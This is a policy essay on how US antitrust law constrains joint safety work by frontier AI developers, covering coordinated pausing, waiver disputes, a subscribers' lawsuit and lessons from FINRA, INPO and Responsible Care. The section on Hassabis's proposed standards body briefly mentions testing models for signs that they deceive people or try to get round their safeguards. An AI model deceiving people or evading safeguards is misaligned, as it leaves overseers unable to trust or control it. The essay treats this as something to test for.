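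Suppose three developers hire one laboratory to test whether their models would help someone make a pathogen. A plaintiff would struggle to show harm, because each company still sets its own prices and release dates. If the developers also agree not to release any model until the laboratory approves it, the plaintiff can point to delayed releases as evidence of harm. The developers might reply that customers buy more confidently when they trust the test, and the plaintiff would ask why publishing the results was not enough.

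Private plaintiffs who win such a case can recover three times their losses, and a court can make any one party to the agreement pay the whole sum.

No court has ruled on a joint safety institution for frontier AI, so the table gives only the probable treatment of each form.

| Form | Probable treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Low risk for test methods, weaknesses and incidents | Exchanging release dates, prices or training plans |
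| Common standards | Rule of reason | Writing a standard to keep out smaller rivals |
| Mutual testing | Rule of reason, fairly low risk | Letting product teams see a rival's unreleased model |
| A shared testing body | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Giving the body a veto over releases |
| A self-regulatory organisation with sanctions | High risk without government supervision | Telling customers to avoid a company that breaks the rules |
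| Agreed limits on pace | Highest risk, possibly illegal per se | Agreeing on dates or computing limits |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. It compares exchanging information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which regulators have long accepted. Discussions of capabilities, release timing and spending on training are closer to what the law forbids.

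The antitrust risk for an organisation that imposes sanctions depends heavily on who supervises it. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that fined its members and boycotted shops selling copies of their designs, even though the guild considered copying a form of theft. But in Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Court let the exchange's fixed commissions stand because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to oversee them. An AI standards body that dropped government oversight to move faster would give up its best legal protection.

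An agreed slowdown may be illegal per se, but this is uncertain. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see it as a restriction on output, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it. The companies could cite Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979), in which the Supreme Court cautioned against condemning outright a kind of arrangement that courts have little experience of, since courts have little experience of rivals slowing their research because they fear the results. But if the companies won that argument, the court would still judge the slowdown under the rule of reason, where safety is a weaker defence than they might expect.

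### Safety as a defence

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot rely on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Court wrote that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and that arguments for exempting an industry belonged before Congress.

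Safety staff who say that competition makes AI companies cut corners are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They may have better evidence, but the Court rejected the engineers' defence because it refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety.

In the same decision, the Court accepted that professional rules can help a market work, so companies can still defend a safety agreement by its benefits to competition. A common test that lets customers compare models has such a benefit. An agreement to withhold better models because they are too dangerous is harder to defend this way.

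Specialists disagree about how much room antitrust law leaves for safety agreements between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unattributed answers from a panel of antitrust experts. One thought the 1978 decision arguably stops regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and feared that if safety could excuse such an agreement, other social aims would be accepted as excuses too. Another expected the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation, but pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

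### A captured vote and a delayed device

Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) arose from a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the code, and many American states and cities adopt it as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires, and proposed adding it to the code's approved materials. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390.

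Allied had technically followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. The Court distinguished such a packed vote from standards based on expert judgement and set through procedures that prevent members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. A standards body for AI would need such procedures because its members would vote on tests their competitors must pass.

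Allied had argued that its conduct was lobbying, since governments adopt the code. Companies may, without breaking antitrust law, petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Court refused to extend that protection to a vote in a private association whose members had money at stake. AI developers may therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, but they take a much greater antitrust risk if they agree on the same limit among themselves.

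The case closest to that of AI developers involved carmakers. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on these devices without royalties and had presented their joint work as a public service. The department alleged that they had used it to make sure that none of them fitted a device before the others were ready. The defendants settled later that year without admitting the charges, and no court ever decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred the companies from restraining one another's work on pollution controls.

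The AI companies' purpose is easier to defend than the carmakers', because pacing would delay a dangerous product, while the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device. But both arrangements require each company to wait for its rivals. A joint body could also repeat what the Justice Department accused the carmakers of in 1969 if its members agreed not to introduce an expensive safeguard until all of them were ready.

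Companies that agree to stricter standards can also face antitrust investigations. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into four carmakers that had agreed with California on tighter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the inquiry in early 2020 without taking action.

### What existing law protects

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some joint work. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason and cannot treat it as illegal per se. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages.

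Developers could use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act for a joint laboratory that studies how to monitor a model's reasoning, but not for an agreement to slow down together. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information or the venture's results. A promise to stop training larger models until the joint laboratory had finished its work would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

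A standards body qualifies for the Act's protection only if it follows open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal. Even then, the Act protects the body, not the companies taking part in it.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and receive a business review letter, a public reply stating whether the department currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a proposed exchange of cyber-threat information among energy companies. The department can still sue if a plan turns out to harm competition, and the letter does not prevent private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the FTC from suing.

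The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The federal government can sponsor such an agreement between competitors if the president finds a threat to national defence and the attorney general finds that nothing less restrictive would work. It used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

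An antitrust "waiver" for AI could mean any of these measures, which differ mainly in how much they protect a company from private lawsuits.

| Measure | Who provides it | Effect on a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Congress | Can rule it out |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | Gives companies a defence |
| Notice under the Cooperative Research Act | The companies file it themselves | Limits damages to actual losses |
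| Business review letter | The Justice Department | None directly, though it may persuade a court |
| Policy statement | The Justice Department and the FTC | None directly, though it may persuade a court |

### Coordinated Pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a system of joint pauses three years before Amodei's essay. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) they set out five steps:

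1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause together when a model fails a safety test. Developers could take part voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model failed. Or the law could require the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett found the scheme promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially the difficulty of avoiding antitrust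 violations.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the legal risk depends heavily on how a pause is arranged. A company that decides on its own to pause is fairly safe, but if rivals all pause at once, the notices they sent each other could become evidence of an agreement. Signing an agreement to pause is the riskiest option. A common auditor helps less than it might seem to, because competitors who coordinate through an intermediary can still be parties to one agreement. If a statute requires the pause, the companies are obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

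The scheme is easier to defend than a general slowdown because a pause begins only after a failed test, covers only related work and ends when safeguards are in place. Its weak point is that the other developers must stop too. A plaintiff could argue that a company whose own model passed every test would have continued if it had not promised its rivals to wait.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This request was narrower than his plan, because permission to talk about safety would not by itself let competitors agree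 to limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Those agreements carry most of the legal risk.

OpenAI took the view that it needed no waiver. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because Lehane was describing lower-risk work, while Amodei also wanted to limit the pace of development.

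The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied the same day at an event in Washington, stressing that he was giving his personal opinion. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers to entry, and Mondaq quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

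A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their nearly weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to release models less often would weaken the sign of healthy competition he had cited.

Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, wrote that existing laws already covered dangerous or unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an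 exemption suggests.

The Justice Department was more accommodating than Ferguson. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his division monitored information sharing among AI companies but was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who had since taken charge of antitrust, said the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. That guidance was issued in 2014 to reassure companies that they can exchange technical information about attacks, as long as they avoid subjects such as prices and business plans.

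Woodward also offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported him as saying that nobody had asked for a meeting. This was only five days after Amodei's essay, so the lack of requests is weak evidence that the companies were not serious. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. This goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

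Companies have some reason to complain that the rules are unclear. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by that summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted guidance or business review letters and opposed an antitrust exemption. One lacked confidence that the current agencies would perform well.

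US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American companies. Asianet Newsable reported that Bloomberg's source said in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would reduce the legal risk of sharing incident reports between rivals, but it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

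### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court told the engineers something similar in 1978.

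The plaintiffs date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they also cite the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Both concessions closely follow the case law.

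To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that alleged telephone companies had behaved alike but gave too little reason to think they had agreed to do so. The plaintiffs here have more than that, since the executives replied to one another in public. But agreeing with an essay is different from promising to delay a product. Altman's only firm promise that day was to bring in evaluators, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought an agreement on pace had yet to be made.

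Later events give the plaintiffs more evidence. OpenAI shelved a model that same month, Anthropic says it delayed training its next one, and Lehane has confirmed private talks. The companies can answer that each acted for its own reasons, and the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI an obvious one. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got less for their money than they otherwise would have, which is difficult when nobody knows what the companies would have released.

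*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in a filing on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused to let it split off in mid-November. The dispute was about how SpaceXAI would have to defend itself and did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

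### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 provides for regular meetings between the companies that signed it. An invitation from the president does not exempt what they agree on there from the Sherman Act. In the 1930s a group of oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later said that federal officials had known about it. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940) the Supreme Court held that even if officials had tacitly approved the plan, their approval could not have given the companies immunity.

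The meetings clause still has some practical value. The Justice Department would find it awkward to sue companies merely for holding meetings the president had requested, and the companies can cite the accord to show that they had a legitimate reason to meet. The clause does not protect them if they use the meetings to agree on release dates. It also does not bind private plaintiffs, who sued over the companies' public statements before the accord existed. The meetings would become a legal defence only if the government used a process such as the one in the Defense Production Act.

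The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December leaves this gap open. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance cites the accord on internal controls and explains how prosecutors will judge a company's own efforts to prevent misconduct. That is a separate question from which agreements the company may make with its competitors.

### When the law is a real barrier

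Antitrust law is a real barrier to an agreement on the pace of AI development. If the leading developers privately agreed to cap their training runs or wait six months before a release, they would risk criminal charges and triple damages, and their best argument is one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A careful general counsel would advise against signing. A private body that can punish its members or block their releases without government supervision also faces serious risk. In these cases, an executive who asks for a statute first is giving an honest reason for holding back.

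Competition law is a poor excuse for refusing embedded evaluators, not publishing safety tests or rushing a release, because none of those decisions requires an agreement with a rival. It is almost as poor an excuse for withholding accounts of accidents. Without any exemption from the law, the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange such information, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models.

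Legal doubt burdens companies even where they would probably win in court. The Forum's members spent about a year with their lawyers before they could exchange fairly safe kinds of information, and the subscribers sued within a week of some supportive posts. A company with little enthusiasm for a shared testing body can treat such doubts as reason enough not to join. A company that wants the body can write down exactly what members would share and who would decide on releases, then ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The request would take months and could end in a refusal, but the company would get an answer about a specific plan instead of being left with a general worry about antitrust.

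Competition law also explains less of the executives' resistance than readers might infer from the argument over a waiver. Amodei, who raised the legal problem most prominently, wants more coordination, while Zuckerberg and Huang object for reasons that an antitrust exemption would not address.

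## What self-regulation in other industries shows

Competitors in other industries have set up bodies that write rules for them, inspect them and sometimes punish them. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal for AI on one of these, FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Nuclear operators and chemical companies chose different designs.

| | FINRA | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Responsible Care |
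|---|---|---|---|
| Founding event | The crash of 1929 and the laws that followed | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Bhopal chemical leak, 1984 |
| Who must join | Nearly all brokers, by law | Nobody by law, but insurance makes refusal very hard | Every member of the trade association |
| What it inspects | Finances, records and sales | Whole plants, about every two years | Nothing at first; outside certification since 2005 |
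| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which usually ends a broker's business | Suspension, or a report to the regulator | Expulsion from the association |
| Government's role | Approves rules and reviews punishments | Regulates the same plants separately | None in the programme |
| Evidence of effect | Hard to measure | Large safety gains with several causes | No faster cuts in pollution, some sign of fewer accidents |

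### FINRA

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but many dealers traded elsewhere. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form an association to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Dealers who disliked this arrangement had to weigh it against direct regulation by the SEC. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, thought the government should keep its power in reserve, like a shotgun behind the door.

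Membership in the dealers' association was voluntary at first, although members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress made it compulsory in 1983, except for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. The SEC (2023) narrowed the 1983 exception to bring in firms that trade with their own money across several markets. An SEC commissioner argued that FINRA needed authority over these firms even though the SEC already had it. With few exceptions, a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules cannot resign and stay in business.

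FINRA files its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve the important ones. A section of the U.S. Code, *Registered securities associations*, forbids rules that burden competition more than the law's purposes require. FINRA's examiners check firms' finances, records and treatment of customers. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, a record penalty at the time. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78s*, the SEC can overturn a punishment, revoke a self-regulator's registration or remove its officers.

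Critics disagree about whether FINRA has too much power or uses it too little. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected that FINRA sets its own agenda, salaries and budget and is not truly accountable to the public, the industry or the government. But a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud partly through a member firm.

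Courts have also begun to limit FINRA's power to expel members, its strongest penalty. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a company out of business without government review. If Congress made membership in an AI standards body compulsory, an expelled developer could make the same argument.

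Nobody knows how much safer FINRA makes investors. Nearly every broker has to belong, so researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare them with. According to a FINRA speech on the history of the self-regulatory model, its last comprehensive public review was in 2004.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The president's commission on the accident recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

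*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, was the first detailed account of how the nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident, and its title sums up the operators' motive. Officials told Rees that each utility had kept to itself before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities understood that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, thinks this shared liability is why the industry acted so quickly.

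The operators had little to lose by joining. Most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a careful utility could not lose customers to a careless one. In the earlier two-company example, *s*, the sales a lone joiner loses, would be zero. A company would then join if it thought its rival was more than one-third likely to join, down from two-thirds when *s* was 1.

The best public description of the inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write and review their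 report. They also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference held most Novembers, INPO's president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

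The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer sees INPO's assessments and charges better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the National Commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss dropping the utility. No utility had ever tried to leave. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) confirms that every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor, now 22 in total, has stayed a member.

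The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, inspects plants for compliance with federal rules, while INPO grades them against higher standards. INPO expects utilities to report violations to the NRC themselves, but makes sure the NRC learns of any they do not report.

INPO and the NRC worked together most visibly at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. They followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company's response did not satisfy them. The NRC ordered the plant to close in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs, which showed other utilities that INPO could end careers. But more than two years of pressure from INPO had failed to fix the plant, which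 stopped running only when the government ordered it to.

American nuclear plants became safer. They had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the National Commission reported a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Every operator had joined INPO, so nobody can say what would have happened without it. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits several causes, including the utilities' own safety culture and a strong independent regulator.

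INPO and the NRC have also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. INPO began special reviews of such leaks the next year.

INPO keeps its grades within the industry, so the public cannot check them. It argues that plant staff speak frankly only if the reports stay private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Another worry is that the regulator will do less because the industry's inspectors do so much. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

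### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could not protect its reputation by itself.

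The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes did not set the results companies had to achieve. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste but chose its own target. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company.

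*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked without sanctions. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report what they release. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of Responsible Care members in the sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

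Plants make different products on different scales, so King and Lenox could not simply compare tonnes:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A chemical that demands emergency action when a single pound escapes counted 5,000 times as much as one with a limit of 5,000 pounds.
2. For each year and type of product, they predicted a plant's releases from its number of employees. The gap between actual and predicted releases was the plant's score.
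3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, and polluted more than others in the same type of business. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, comparing each company before and after it joined or left. They found no significant effect, but most members had joined at the start, so there were few changes in membership to study. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

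The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their releases faster than before, while members continued at their old rate. Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

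Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) gives reasons why such a programme may disappoint. A company with a poor record may join to hide it (adverse selection). After joining, it may make less effort because nobody is checking (moral hazard).

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class both this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that Responsible Care was counterproductive, a stronger conclusion than King and Lenox drew themselves.

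Self-regulation may work better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and their published results favoured the programme. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company may therefore use advice on preventing explosions without being forced to, but put off a costly cut in emissions.

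The association also replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and, from 2005, required every participant to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The verdict of 2000 therefore applies to a design that the industry no longer uses. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme live up to its promise.

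### What separates the three

A shared reputation helps explain why companies start such bodies. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public or government distrusted or thought unsafe. The nuclear and chemical industries both had this motive, but their results differed. King and Lenox point out that a company can protect a shared reputation by improving its image instead of its conduct.

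This temptation is stronger if the body that sets safety standards also lobbies. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power. The National Commission told oil companies to keep any safety institute separate from their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of opposing stricter rules, but the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

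The cases differ more clearly in how companies were inspected. INPO sent experienced engineers to inspect plants, while the chemical association at first accepted forms that companies had filled in themselves. Good inspectors are expensive. In 2010, INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, roughly ten times what CAISI receives today. It matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually cannot do.

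Sanctions matter because some companies will ignore bad news. FINRA can fine or expel a firm. INPO relies on embarrassment and insurance costs. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs up both pressures. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, who can investigate a company and have no commercial interest in the result.

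Voluntary schemes can fail badly when they replace a regulator. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it fundamentally flawed. Electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the government held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

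Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because INPO met nearly all the conditions at once. It also had few members, and they hardly competed when it began. INPO survived after several states opened their electricity markets to competition, so an established body can apparently withstand some competition among its members. Its survival does not show whether fierce competitors could have founded it.

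### Where AI differs

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, which makes peer pressure easier to organise. But one company's absence would matter much more than the absence of one utility out of 22. No American agency licenses frontier developers, so no agency can shut one down as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that could make leaving expensive.

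AI developers' reputations are only partly shared. The breach of Hugging Face led to questions about the whole industry, but customers can tell ChatGPT from Claude, and a developer can advertise itself as more careful than its rivals. That gives it a reason to invest in its own safety work, but less reason to help rivals improve theirs.

Technical change makes INPO's methods harder to copy. INPO inspects a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the National Commission that his industry kept moving to new places and new technologies, and AI developers could make that objection with more force. A grade valid for two years would mean little for a model that its developer replaces after a few months. An inspectorate could instead grade things that change more slowly, such as a company's security, its monitoring and how it handles warnings from staff.

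INPO also borrows inspectors from other utilities. In AI, those inspectors would be a competitor's researchers, looking at work worth billions of dollars. The government's offshore drilling regulator pointed out the same problem among oil companies, which compete on technology much more than nuclear operators do.

Having foreign rivals need not prevent companies from cooperating on safety. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include all American nuclear utilities and two Chinese state-owned power companies. Members visit one another's plants and share accounts of accidents. However, American utilities don't compete with Chinese power companies for customers, whereas American AI developers compete with Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download.

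The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI has no settled measure of safety. Nuclear operators track emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and chemical plants report pounds of pollutant. AI developers have test scores, which depend on how the tests are run, and incidents, which outsiders mostly learn about from the companies. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because a federal law had required plants to report their releases since 1987, two years before the American programme began. Judging an AI standards body in the same way will require comparable records from before it starts, including records from companies that refuse to join.

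## The 2026 plan for an industry standards authority

In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI that the US government would oversee. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one without the government. Five days after news of their plan came out, the White House and six companies signed an accord under which each company monitors its own models and hires its own auditor.

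### Hassabis's proposal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules in June, and Google's already used FINRA's structure, according to Lawfare, a law and national security site. Demis Hassabis personally called for such a body on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year.

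Events in June had made rivals more willing to consider the plan. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the government's action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer that dislikes regulation may still prefer a review of known length to an order without warning.

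Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a body that would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are tests with comparable scores, and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Other models, for instance from start-ups or universities, are exempt.
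2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. They look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. If a critical weakness comes to light after release, the developer and the body deal with it together.
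5. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US market.

Hassabis wrote that the last step "could quickly follow". He did not say whether Congress would have to pass a law first, though a private body cannot by itself bar a company from a market.

He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need large amounts of computing power and salaries high enough to attract leading researchers. The essay's plan includes board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In the Axios interview he went further, saying that a majority of the board should be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

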